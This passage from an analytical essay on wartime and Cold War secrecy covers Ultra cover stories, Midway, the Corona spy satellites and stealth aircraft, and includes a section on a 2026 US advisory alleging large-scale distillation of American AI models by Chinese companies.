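A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a German officer thinks the odds that the Allies have broken his cipher are 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 per cent. He then hears of an attack that nothing else explains, and judges that such an attack is three times likelier if the cipher is broken than if it is sound. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his odds by three. After three such attacks, each independent of the others, they are

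(1/20) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/20,

or 27 to 20, a probability of about 57 per cent. He now thinks it more likely than not that the enemy is reading his messages.

Now suppose an aircraft flies over each convoy before the attack. An attack after a sighting is about as likely whether or not the cipher is broken, so each attack leaves his odds that it is broken near 1 to 20.

Imperfect cover becomes less effective with repeated use. If each attack is still 1.1 times as likely when the cipher is broken as when it is secure, three attacks barely change the odds that it is broken, but thirty raise them to about 17 to 20. This is a reason to refuse some operations even when a cover story is available, and to save the intelligence for important targets.

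The starting odds matter just as much. An officer who starts with odds of 1 to 20,000 that the cipher is broken and sees the same three unexplained attacks ends at 27 to 20,000, or about 1 to 740, and will probably look for a traitor instead. The German naval staff reasoned much like this, and their belief in Allied radar made surprising attacks seem likely even if Enigma was secure. The owner of a secret cannot count on such an opponent and has to arrange cover for one who starts with an open mind.

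### Midway and Yamamoto

Two American episodes tested the Japanese navy's confidence in its codes more severely. In June 1942 the US Navy won the Battle of Midway after codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would strike. On 7 June, as the battle was ending, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of the plan in advance. Its story listed Japanese warships by name and grouped them as the Japanese had. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen a secret dispatch on the ship bringing him home from the Pacific. The article did not mention codebreaking, but a careful reader could have inferred it from the detail.

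The government drew more attention to the article by asking a grand jury in Chicago to consider charges. The navy then would not explain to the jurors what harm the article could do, because that would have confirmed the secret, and the jurors declined to indict anyone. Some American officers blamed the *Tribune* when the Japanese changed their main naval code that August. But navies replaced their codes routinely, and no known Japanese record connects this change with the article. Japan may have missed the article, even though it was on public sale in Chicago.

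In April 1943 American codebreakers read a message that gave the timetable for an inspection tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet. On 18 April American fighters flew several hundred miles from Guadalcanal, met his aircraft near Bougainville almost exactly on schedule and shot it down, killing him. Such an encounter is far more than three times as likely if someone has read the timetable. In the odds example, one such attack could outweigh many ordinary ones as evidence.

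The Americans spread a cover story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft. This could explain how they knew he was flying, but it was a weaker explanation of how the fighters arrived at the right moment so far from base. The Japanese navy still did not conclude that the Americans were reading its main code. The Americans had decided that killing one irreplaceable commander justified risking a source that supplied intelligence every week, and their success alone hardly shows that the decision was sound.

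### What AI services give away

An AI company that sells access to a model also has to use the model to profit from it. Customers send requests and receive the model's answers, which anyone can save and use to train another model, a technique called distillation. A developer writes many thousands of questions, collects the stronger model's responses and adjusts a second model until it responds in a similar way. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning steps, known as the chain of thought, are especially useful because the second model can learn the method along with the result.

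On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the six had together extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but allege that these companies broke the terms of use, evaded restrictions on access from China and made distillation the core of their development.

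| Company | Period | American models | Alleged use or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi-K3, GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software skills for M2 |
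| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens |

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many routes so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. They used cloud platforms, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

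Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems are a reason to treat the individual entries with caution, though they do not refute the main charge. The totals also do not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

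China rejected the accusation the next day. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called it unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson gives a more substantive reply, describing distillation as a common and neutral technique, saying that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatening countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Neither ministry answered the charges against particular companies. In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) knew of no such answer from the companies either as of 10 September.

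The wartime comparison holds in one respect. Using a secret reveals something about it, and the owner can choose how much. A company can withhold its strongest model, as the Admiralty spared some ships, but then it gives up the income from selling access. It can also hide the model's chain of thought or limit how much each customer can ask. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could produce. They also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, since each sees only part of a campaign.

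The agencies' most warlike suggestion is that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the stolen training data less useful. Like Tate's minefield, this works only while the other side believes what it receives, and the agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An AI company usually has no equivalent of Ultra for checking whether the deception succeeded, and if it suspects the wrong customer, an honest user gets a worse answer.

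The comparison fails in two respects. A cover story could protect Ultra, but it would not help against a distiller, who already knows that the model exists and wants its answers. Distillation also transfers ability gradually and leaves the original model working as well as before, whereas one convincing piece of evidence could have ended Ultra within days.

A model distilled from another model's answers learns from the questions its developer thought to ask, and it may do worse on everything else. The developer still needs computers, engineers and a model of its own to train. A thief with the weights would have the complete original model, including abilities its owner had never offered to customers. A company can therefore lose much of its commercial lead through distillation while its weights remain secret. It can also defend against theft and distillation separately, because limits on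 outbound data can obstruct the copying of a huge file without stopping short answers. Distillation may even make theft less attractive, since a rival that can buy most of what it wants has less reason to mount an expensive operation for the rest.

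## How the Corona spy satellites were hidden behind a public science program

Britain could pass off a decrypt as an agent's report, but the United States could not hide a rocket launch. When it began launching hardware for its first spy satellites in 1959, people on the Californian coast could see the rockets, and foreign observers could track whatever reached orbit. The government therefore announced the launches but lied about their purpose.

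Corona was the code name for a series of spy satellites that the CIA and the Air Force ran together. From 1960 to 1972, the satellites photographed the Soviet Union, China and other countries that American observers could not enter freely. The United States had earlier tried cameras on balloons, and from July 1956 it flew the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Soviet territory. Those flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

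A Thor rocket carried each satellite into a low orbit that passed near both poles, so the Earth's rotation brought almost every country beneath it. The camera swept from side to side and wound its exposed film into a capsule. The capsule separated over the Pacific, fell through the atmosphere and opened a parachute, and an aircraft trailing hooks caught it in mid-air. If the aircraft missed, crews could recover the capsule from the sea.

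Dropping film from orbit was the designers' fallback, the historian Jeffery Charlston explains in the spaceflight history journal Quest (2010). The Air Force wanted pictures by radio within hours, but television cameras were too slow for a satellite that passed over its target in moments. Another plan was to develop the film on board, scan it and transmit the result, but radio links could not carry enough data in the short time a ground station was in range. Returning the film in a capsule was simpler, but it required a large, visible recovery operation that the government also had to explain.

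### A public cancellation and a public replacement

The Air Force had been developing reconnaissance satellites for several years under an unclassified name, Weapon System 117L, and outsiders knew about much of the work. To hide Corona, the government first had to make part of that project appear to end. President Eisenhower endorsed Corona in February 1958, according to the CIA's *CORONA* (2015). In March the CIA took over its security, and the government publicly cancelled some of the Air Force's efforts while the CIA secretly continued the film-return work. In December the Air Force created Discoverer, officially a scientific satellite programme, to account for the launches.

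The Air Force publicly described another part of its project, first called Sentry and then Samos, as an experiment in satellite reconnaissance. Discoverer was meant to hide that the Corona satellites were already spying from space.

The cover story had to account for everything an outsider could observe:

| Visible fact | Public explanation | Real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launches from Vandenberg, California | Too few launch pads at Cape Canaveral in Florida | A safe route to a polar orbit |
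| Polar orbit | The safe direction for a rocket leaving Vandenberg | Coverage of the Soviet Union |
| Low orbit | American rockets lacked the power to go higher | Sharper photographs |
| Returning capsule | Medical research on animals | Recovery of the film |

Most of the public explanations were partly true, which made them hard to disprove. The animal research, for example, was real but small in scale. The Air Force planned to send up rhesus monkeys but switched to mice after the Indian government objected, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995).

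The cover programme also came to compete with Corona for money. The CIA could buy cameras without accounting for them in public, but the rockets and much of the other hardware came through the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA. ARPA took the scientific programme seriously and used its control of the budget to demand more launches for science, which raised Corona's projected costs. In a December 1958 settlement, ARPA agreed to pay for 13 Discoverer flights, eight of them for Corona.

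Only a few of the hundreds of people on the project knew its purpose. At Lockheed, the main contractor, the core team for the secret payload had about 30 people, in a workforce that eventually reached about 300. The core team could ask the company's other engineers for help but could not explain what the equipment was for. James Plummer, who managed the project at Lockheed, recalled asking specialists to find surface coatings that would keep the inside of the satellite at the right temperature, which was hard because he could not tell them what was inside.

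Plummer also had to brief a senior Army research official who had no clearance for Corona, and he dodged the official's many questions. The official, a friend of Plummer's boss, later phoned the boss to ask who the idiot was. But secrecy also saved time. The project had few outside reviewers, no series of congressional committees to satisfy and, according to the Air & Space Forces Association, no budget limit. Plummer said the team could make a decision at two in the morning and have a new part in the workshop that afternoon. Compartmentation slowed individual engineers, but the exemption from oversight sped up the project as a whole. Corona is therefore poor evidence that strict secrecy always slows a project, though a private company cannot count on the same exemption.

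### Failures, lost capsules and the end of Discoverer

The first launch attempt, in January 1959, ended on the pad when small rockets on the upper stage fired too early. The second reached orbit but carried neither a camera nor a capsule. Discoverer 2, launched on 13 April 1959, carried a capsule but released it at the wrong time. The capsule was supposed to come down near Hawaii but fell near Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic where Soviet companies mined coal.

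American search parties did not find the capsule, and some officials suspected that Soviet miners had. If so, the Soviets got a close look at an American re-entry capsule, but it contained no film or camera. Corona's numbered series of camera missions began only with Discoverer 4. On later flights, the camera stayed on the satellite and burned up with it, so nobody could recover the most valuable hardware from a stray capsule. Losing a capsule with exposed film would have been worse, because Soviet technicians could have developed the film and seen how much detail it held.

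More public failures followed. Two launches in June 1959 fell short of orbit, and the mice aboard the first died. Two more missions went wrong in August, and managers paused launches to make changes. In February 1960 Discoverer 10 broke up soon after launch and scattered debris over the launch site. Officials discussed cancelling the programme. A science programme could survive these failures more easily than a declared intelligence programme, because national defence did not seem to depend on it.

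On 10 August 1960 Discoverer 13 went up without a camera, and its capsule came down in the Pacific about 330 nautical miles from Hawaii. Because the capsule held nothing secret, the government could celebrate it in public, and Eisenhower received the American flag it had carried. Discoverer 14 followed on 18 August with a camera and film, and an aircraft caught its capsule the next day. The satellite had photographed 1.65 million square nautical miles, about twice the Soviet area that the U-2s had covered in four years.

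Eisenhower was reportedly so impressed by the first photographs brought back from a Corona satellite that he ordered complete secrecy about them to keep the Soviets from objecting. The order changed as it passed down the chain of command. By the time it reached the workers, it was an instruction to destroy the capsule that had carried the photographs, so they beat it to pieces and threw it away.

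According to *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* (Perry, 1973), an official history that was itself secret, the scientific cover story was fairly easy to maintain while most missions failed, but it became harder once capsules came back regularly. Scientists then wanted to know when their own experiments would fly, or at least when they would receive the biological and astronomical data that Discoverer was supposedly collecting, and the program had little to give them.

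GRAB, a US Navy satellite launched in June 1960, had a better cover than Corona. It secretly detected Soviet air-defence radars, but it also carried a real instrument for measuring solar radiation. The public knew only about that instrument, and fewer than 200 people knew the details of the secret project's development. Both instruments could fit on one small satellite because detecting radar, unlike Corona's photography, did not require a capsule or a fleet of recovery aircraft.

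The government dropped the Discoverer name in early 1962. Perry gives Discoverer 37, launched on 13 January, as the last, although some lists extend the name to later launches. After that, the Pentagon announced Corona flights and its other military launches only as Defense Department satellite launches. This gave scientists no explanation to test and prevented outsiders from using the names to identify reconnaissance satellites. NASA, the civilian space agency, unintentionally helped because its satellites had begun to return interesting scientific results, which drew attention away from Discoverer.

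A Corona satellite launched in April 1964 failed to return its capsule on command, and the capsule eventually fell in the mountains of western Venezuela. Farm workers found it in July. The farmer tried to sell it, and local people pried off pieces to use as tools and toys before a photographer told the US embassy. American officials collected what was left and described it as a NASA experiment that had gone astray. This explanation mostly satisfied the press, but for weeks any interested buyer could have obtained the capsule. Later capsules carried the promise of a reward in eight languages instead of the word "secret".

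### What Moscow could work out

Soviet officials had good reason to think that American satellites were photographing their country. The United States had openly announced Samos, a reconnaissance satellite program. Any country that could track Discoverer knew that it flew low over the poles and repeatedly crossed the Soviet Union, and the American press reported that it sent capsules back. Soviet engineers were also developing a similar satellite, Zenit, which returned its camera and film to Earth, so they would very likely have recognized Corona's purpose. Zenit first flew successfully in April 1962, under the uninformative public name Kosmos 4.

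The Soviet leadership objected to spy planes much more fiercely than to satellites. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960), from a Soviet archive, records a meeting in Paris on 15 May 1960, two weeks after the loss of Powers's U-2. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expressed outrage to French President Charles de Gaulle that American aircraft had violated Soviet airspace.

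The next day, Khrushchev denounced the United States at the opening of a summit meeting hosted by de Gaulle. According to *This Day in Cold War History* (2010), de Gaulle complained that a newly launched Soviet satellite had crossed France 18 times without his permission, and he asked Khrushchev how he could know that it carried no cameras. Vernon Walters, who interpreted for Eisenhower, gave a first-hand account of the summit in *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974), which first appeared in the CIA's journal.

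According to Eisenhower's memoirs, Khrushchev answered that he was talking about aeroplanes, and that any country was free to photograph Soviet territory from satellites. This is an opponent's recollection, published five years later. If Khrushchev said this, he conceded little, because the first Corona photographs were still three months away. Even so, the account fits what he said in 1964, when he told William Benton, a visiting former American senator, that Soviet satellites photographed American bases, and offered to show him the pictures.

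The Soviet Union did protest between these two remarks, proposing in June 1962 that the United Nations declare using satellites to collect intelligence over foreign territory incompatible with the peaceful exploration of space. The proposal shows that the Soviet government knew what American satellites were for. It dropped the demand the following year, by which time it had its own reconnaissance satellites to protect.

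The Soviets may still have been unsure how good the American photographs were. Early Corona pictures could reveal objects about 35 to 40 feet across, and by 1972 the figure was 6 to 10 feet. The difference mattered for deception, because a crude wooden missile that might fool analysts at 40 feet might be recognizable as a fake at 6. American officials feared such deception, and Plummer's colleagues believed that the Soviets would build dummies if they learned about the cameras.

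An outsider could estimate the resolution only roughly. A camera's image is smaller than the ground it covers by the ratio of its height to the focal length of its lens:

100 nautical miles ÷ 24 inches ≈ 300,000.

An object 35 feet across made a mark about 35 thousandths of a millimetre wide on Corona's early film. If height and focal length stayed the same, a 6-foot object made a mark about 6 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Soviet trackers could measure the satellite's height and guess the longest lens that would fit inside it. They could not observe how fine the film was, how steady the satellite was or how well the camera compensated for its own motion. These details accounted for most of the sixfold improvement in resolution.

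They also could not easily tell how much film each capsule held. The load rose from 10 pounds to 80 over the life of the programme, and by the end one mission could stay up for 19 days and photograph 8.4 million square nautical miles. Tracking a satellite would reveal how long its mission lasted and what ground it passed over, but not which parts the camera photographed or which parts clouds obscured.

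All this shows that the content of the secret was hard to infer, but not that Moscow never obtained it. Soviet records that might settle this, such as an intelligence estimate of Corona's resolution or instructions for hiding equipment from it, do not seem to have become public. There is also no sign that Soviet intelligence made the Corona camera one of its top priorities. Moscow did care about the technical details of American satellites in general. In 1978, according to the naval journal Proceedings (1980), the American press reported that someone had sold Moscow the manual for a later satellite, the KH-11.

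Corona is a weak counterexample to the claim that determined states steal every secret, because the Soviet Union worked out from public evidence that the United States had spy satellites, and nobody knows how hard it tried to learn the rest.

### Why both governments kept quiet

Corona kept working against an enemy who knew about it. Soviet commanders could move some equipment indoors when a satellite was due, but they could not easily hide a railway, an airfield or a concrete silo. German commanders, by contrast, could have changed the Enigma machine if they had accepted that the Allies were reading its messages. Corona's photographs eventually showed all the Soviet missile complexes, every class of Soviet submarine and a complete inventory of fighters and bombers.

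The American government nevertheless refused to admit the programme existed, mainly for political reasons. An official admission would have publicly challenged Moscow, and Khrushchev might have felt obliged to respond. The U-2 had shown how this could happen. Soviet radar had tracked the aircraft from its first flights in 1956, and Moscow had complained privately, but the overflights became an international crisis only when Khrushchev could display a wreck and a living pilot. Washington had first claimed that the aircraft was studying the weather. Perry notes that officials remembered this embarrassment and worried that linking Corona to the supposedly scientific Discoverer would damage American credibility again.

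Khrushchev also had reasons to keep quiet. A public complaint would have told Soviet citizens and allies that American cameras passed overhead every day and that their government could not stop them. It would also have drawn attention to Corona's photographs, which showed that the United States had far more missiles than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had boasted of large numbers of missiles, and many Americans, including John F. Kennedy during his presidential campaign, had believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. Once the Soviet Union's own Zenit satellites began to fly, a ban on photography from space would also have deprived Moscow of a source of intelligence.

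The Soviet Union also had weaker legal grounds for complaint. It had flown Sputnik over other countries without permission in 1957, and no government had seriously objected. De Gaulle's question in Paris was awkward because any rule Khrushchev applied to American satellites would also apply to his own.

The United States sometimes wanted the Soviets to know what the photographs showed. In 1961 Khrushchev was demanding that Western forces leave West Berlin, and President Kennedy needed him to understand that his boasts about Soviet missiles no longer worked. That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. He implied that the government could see behind the Iron Curtain but did not mention satellites. The United States could reveal this much because the Soviets had no easy way to stop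 the photography. A similar speech about German U-boat positions in 1943 would probably have ended Ultra, because Germany could have changed its ciphers.

Officials became less careful over time. President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in 1967 that space photography alone was worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because it showed how many missiles the enemy had. In May 1972, the month of Corona's last flight, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms-control treaty and promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification". Both sides understood that this phrase included satellites, but the treaty did not name them. The United States did not publicly acknowledge that it had photographic satellites until 1978.

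Soviet tolerance protected Corona's satellites in a way that Soviet ignorance of them could not. The Soviet Union began testing an anti-satellite weapon in 1968 and might have attacked American satellites, but doing so would have put its own at risk. The protection lasted as long as both sides benefited. It allowed the satellites to keep operating, but it would not have stopped a spy from copying the camera's design.

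### The count of missions and the release of 1995

Sources disagree on how many satellites flew. The Air & Space Forces Association counts 130 launches, while Fandom's *KH-4B Corona satellite* gives 144, of which 102 returned usable photographs. The totals probably differ partly because sources count different launches as Corona's. The programme shared hardware with Argon, a mapping programme, and Lanyard, a short-lived attempt at sharper pictures. Perry lists 138 mission numbers for the three programmes together, in series of 66, 52, 17 and 3. His list leaves out the first test launches, and he warns that the records contain duplicates.

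Corona stayed secret for more than two decades after its satellites stopped flying. Until 1992, the US government did not acknowledge the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that had managed American spy satellites since 1961. In 1993 officials were working out how to release Corona's records, with no precedent to follow. The files mixed photographs with code names, cover arrangements, budgets and intelligence from other sources.

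On 22 February 1995, President Bill Clinton signed the order to release the photographs, and Vice President Al Gore announced it at CIA headquarters two days later. The government transferred more than 800,000 images to public archives over the next 18 months. Scientists wanted them partly as a record of the Earth's environment before civilian satellites began to survey it. Plummer said he was relieved that he could tell his family what he had been doing. Much of what the photographs had contributed to American policy was still classified in 2010, according to Quest.

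## How stealth aircraft stayed secret after their existence leaked

By the early 1970s, Soviet radar could follow aircraft from hundreds of miles away. Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-built aircraft over Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on aircraft that radar would hardly detect, an effort that became known as stealth. The historian Peter Westwick writes in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that the Soviets knew of the work by 1975, but the United States kept most of the details secret for many years.

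Lockheed built a small test aircraft called Have Blue and then the F-117, a ground-attack aircraft. In 1981 Northrop won the contract for the B-2, a much larger stealth bomber.

### Why radar cross-section had to fall ten-thousandfold

A radar sends out pulses of energy and detects an aircraft by the echo. The aircraft's radar cross-section, σ, expresses the strength of that echo as the area of an imaginary target that would return the same echo if it scattered all the energy it caught equally in every direction. A large aircraft can have a tiny cross-section if its shape reflects most of the energy away from the radar.

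The pulse spreads out as it travels, so its intensity at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance R. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The strength of the echo at the radar is therefore proportional to

σ ÷ R⁴.

A radar needs some minimum echo to detect an aircraft, so its maximum detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, σ. DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut the range of Soviet radars by a factor of 10, which meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Westwick notes that an aircraft physically shrunk that much would be the size of a gnat. The designers instead kept their aircraft at roughly normal size and changed how it reflected radar waves.

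The same rule limits the benefit of modest improvements. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) predicted that Soviet engineers would coat existing aircraft with radar-absorbing material and reduce their frontal cross-section tenfold. That would shorten detection range by only 44 per cent, for example from 200 miles to 112, whereas the Americans were aiming for 20.

Shape mattered more than coatings in hiding the aircraft from radar. Lockheed gave the F-117 flat panels, tilted to deflect radar pulses away from their source, because the computers of the 1970s could calculate the reflection from a flat panel but not from a complex curve. By the time Northrop designed the B-2, computers could handle curves, and the curved shape also made the aircraft fly better.

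### From the lowest classification to the highest

Some of the research behind stealth was never classified, and the programme was first classified as Confidential, the lowest level. In 1976 the Pentagon made it a special access programme, open only to people whom officials had individually approved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | DARPA and the Air Force start the programme |
| 1975 | The Soviets know of it |
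| 1976 | The Pentagon restricts it to special access |
| December 1977 | Have Blue makes its first flight |
| August 1980 | The Pentagon announces that stealth exists |
| June 1981 | The F-117 makes its first flight |
| October 1983 | The first F-117 unit is ready for combat |
| Late 1985 | The United States tells Britain about the F-117 |
| November 1988 | The Pentagon acknowledges the F-117 |
| April 1990 | The public sees the aircraft up close |

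*Two Decades of Stealth* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) reports that in 1977 William Perry, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, predicted that stealth would become public within two years. Its existence became public close to when he predicted, but the F-117 stayed officially secret for seven years after its first flight.

The 1980 announcement followed a series of leaks, at least one of them deliberate. According to the press report *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move*, a magazine editor named Schemmer said a senior defence official had briefed him at least two days before the full armed services committees of Congress heard about the project. The committee members were promising strict secrecy while his magazine was being printed. Schemmer had the impression that the Pentagon wanted the story out because of earlier leaks.

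Officials also saw an advantage in disclosure, because a weapon can deter only enemies who know about it. Soviet military theorists took stealth very seriously and developed a theory of how it would transform war in combination with precision-guided weapons. American analysts read the theory and came to value stealth more.

Journalists later learned a good deal about the F-117. In May 1986, two and a half years before the Pentagon admitted that the aircraft existed, *What You Don't See Is What You Get* reported that the government was hiding at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters, which probably cost $40 million to $50 million each. The article was close to the truth, as the programme ended with 59 aircraft at $42.6 million each. But neither number would have helped a Soviet radar operator detect the aircraft.

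The aircraft's shape was a more valuable secret and was better kept. In August 1985, American intelligence agencies produced a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviets might respond to stealth. Its diagram of a stealth aircraft came from the trade magazine *Aviation Week* (Richelson, 2013). The diagram was guesswork and looked little like the real F-117. Even the government's own analysts apparently could not always get the facts. In 1984, the CIA had needed 25 new clearances before its staff could study stealth properly.

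### Hiding an aircraft that had to fly

Lockheed's test aircraft flew from Groom Lake, the Nevada desert site known as Area 51. Years earlier, in 1961, the CIA's inspector general had called the site extremely vulnerable to unauthorised observation. In 1962 a CIA officer suggested photographing it with a Corona satellite to learn what a Soviet satellite might reveal.

The first F-117 unit worked from Tonopah, a remote airfield 160 miles north of Las Vegas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes the routine. Each new F-117 arrived at night in the hold of a C-5 transport. In the early years, work often began an hour after sunset. The unit also flew ordinary A-7 attack jets, which gave it a cover story. Pilots and mechanics who lived near Las Vegas flew to Tonopah once a week on a chartered airliner, came home four days later, and could not tell their families where they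 had been.

The base eventually had housing for 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians. As at Bletchley Park, many workers could know the secret existed while far fewer knew enough to reproduce it.

The United States also protected the F-117 by keeping it out of combat for several years. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger rejected plans to use it in the 1983 invasion of Grenada and the 1986 air raid on Libya because he did not want to reveal it to the Soviet Union so soon. It first saw combat in Panama in 1989. The Admiralty had shown similar restraint when it sometimes spared ships it could have sunk.

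Flying at night probably made the F-117 more dangerous for its pilots. The aircraft had one seat, so new pilots made their first flight in it alone, and for years they made it in the dark. One pilot died in a crash in 1986 and another in 1987. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes both crashes mainly to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up, and says that the cockpit layout contributed.

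Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2. Deseret News' *B-2 Bomber Looks No Bigger Than Bug on Radar, A.F. Says* gives the bomber's price in June 1990 as $815 million. If the 15 per cent applies to that price, security accounted for a little over $100 million of each aircraft. The money went partly on guarding buildings and tracking documents, and partly on paying new employees who waited weeks or months for clearance before they could work on the project.

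The estimate doesn't account for how secrecy hindered collaboration. Lockheed and Northrop both depended on close contact between designers and the workers who built the aircraft, but classification impeded that contact on the B-2. DARPA also kept the two companies from exchanging ideas. One useful idea reached Northrop only because DARPA managers, who had seen a Lockheed proposal for a flying wing, dropped hints. Northrop later made the B-2 a flying wing.

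Westwick's figure is still one of the few estimates of what secrecy costs. It is not far from the 10 per cent slowdown Aschenbrenner imagined for AI laboratories, but it concerns money, and a rough estimate for one bomber is weak evidence about delay. Lockheed built the F-117 quickly, in 31 months from contract to first flight. As with Corona, secrecy kept auditors and most of Congress away. The B-2 lost much of that protection from scrutiny in the mid-1980s, when its rising cost attracted political attention.

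### What the Soviets could read

The Soviets first learned of stealth from trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*, and they continued to follow the Western press. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 CIA memo, according to which one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 per cent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA judged that the Soviets probably understood the American programmes well and had begun to develop stealth themselves.

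Soviet authors' heavy use of Sweetman is weak evidence that the secret held. They may have had nothing better, but an author who had seen stolen documents would have been unlikely to cite them in a military journal. The memo does not show what Soviet intelligence knew beyond press reports.

The press was a poor guide to the most important number. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square metres down to 0.000001, according to Westwick. The largest is five million times the smallest, so by the fourth-root rule the corresponding detection ranges differ by a factor of

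5,000,000^(1/4) ≈ 47.

A radar that could detect the bomber at 235 miles under the highest estimate could detect it at only 5 miles under the lowest. At 600 miles an hour, the bomber would take nearly 24 minutes to cover 235 miles, which is enough time for a defender to send up fighters. It would cover 5 miles in 30 seconds, leaving the defender time to do almost nothing.

Soviet analysts could probably rule out some of these figures, so their real uncertainty was smaller than the full range. But the CIA did not entirely mind the leaks, because the mixture of fact and fantasy made the analysts' work harder. In June 1990 the Air Force itself narrowed the range. To help save the B-2 from budget cuts, it told a Senate subcommittee that the bomber would look no bigger than an insect on a Soviet radar screen.

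Combat was a better test of whether anyone had worked out how to defeat stealth. F-117s attacked Baghdad in January 1991 despite its formidable radar-based defences, and the Air Force lost none of them in the war. This is stronger evidence about what Iraq knew than about what the Soviet Union knew, because the Soviet Union may not have shared its best ideas with Iraq.

### The KGB's shopping list

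The documented Soviet effort to spy on American aerospace companies was much larger than any known effort against Corona's cameras. Western governments learned its scale from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology and spied for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He supplied 4,000 documents, and French President François Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

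The papers described a system in which designers of Soviet weapons requested particular Western documents or equipment. A government commission approved and funded the requests, then assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors, which also used the spy services of Eastern Europe. The budget for these purchases was about half a billion roubles a year, or $1.4 billion according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Each year the collectors brought back around 100,000 documents, about 90 per cent of them unclassified, and thousands of pieces of hardware.

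Weiss, who worked on the American response to the Farewell papers, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB's technology officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements. The Pentagon's report says that the whole collection system satisfied about a third of its requests each year. Both figures can be true, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If each request had a one-in-three chance every year, its chance of success within three years would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent.

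Lockheed ranked third among American defence contractors in how often Soviet requests named them as sources of technology, and Northrop tied for nineteenth. The ranking covers everything the companies made, so it does not prove that stealth was a priority, but the companies that held the secret were certainly espionage targets. The early years were especially risky because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) explains, Soviet collectors often copied weapon technology before the United States had classified it, and stealth had little protection for its first two years.

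One spy, William Bell, came close to the stealth secrets. He was a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who sold documents to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. The Pentagon thought the documents had advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years. Hughes was among the companies that worked on radar and other equipment for stealth aircraft from 1976, according to Pioneers of Stealth, but the Pentagon's summary of the case does not connect Bell's documents with that work.

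The Farewell papers also gave the United States a chance to weaken Soviet espionage. Weiss proposed letting the KGB obtain doctored versions of the products on its list, and the Pentagon used the same channels to pass on misleading information about stealth. Weiss claims that the Soviets never detected the operation, but he is not a neutral judge of his own idea, and nobody has shown how much it misled Soviet designers. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which wrecked the KGB's technology collection in Europe just as stealth aircraft were entering service. The secret may have survived partly for this reason.

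### Two engineers who sold what they knew

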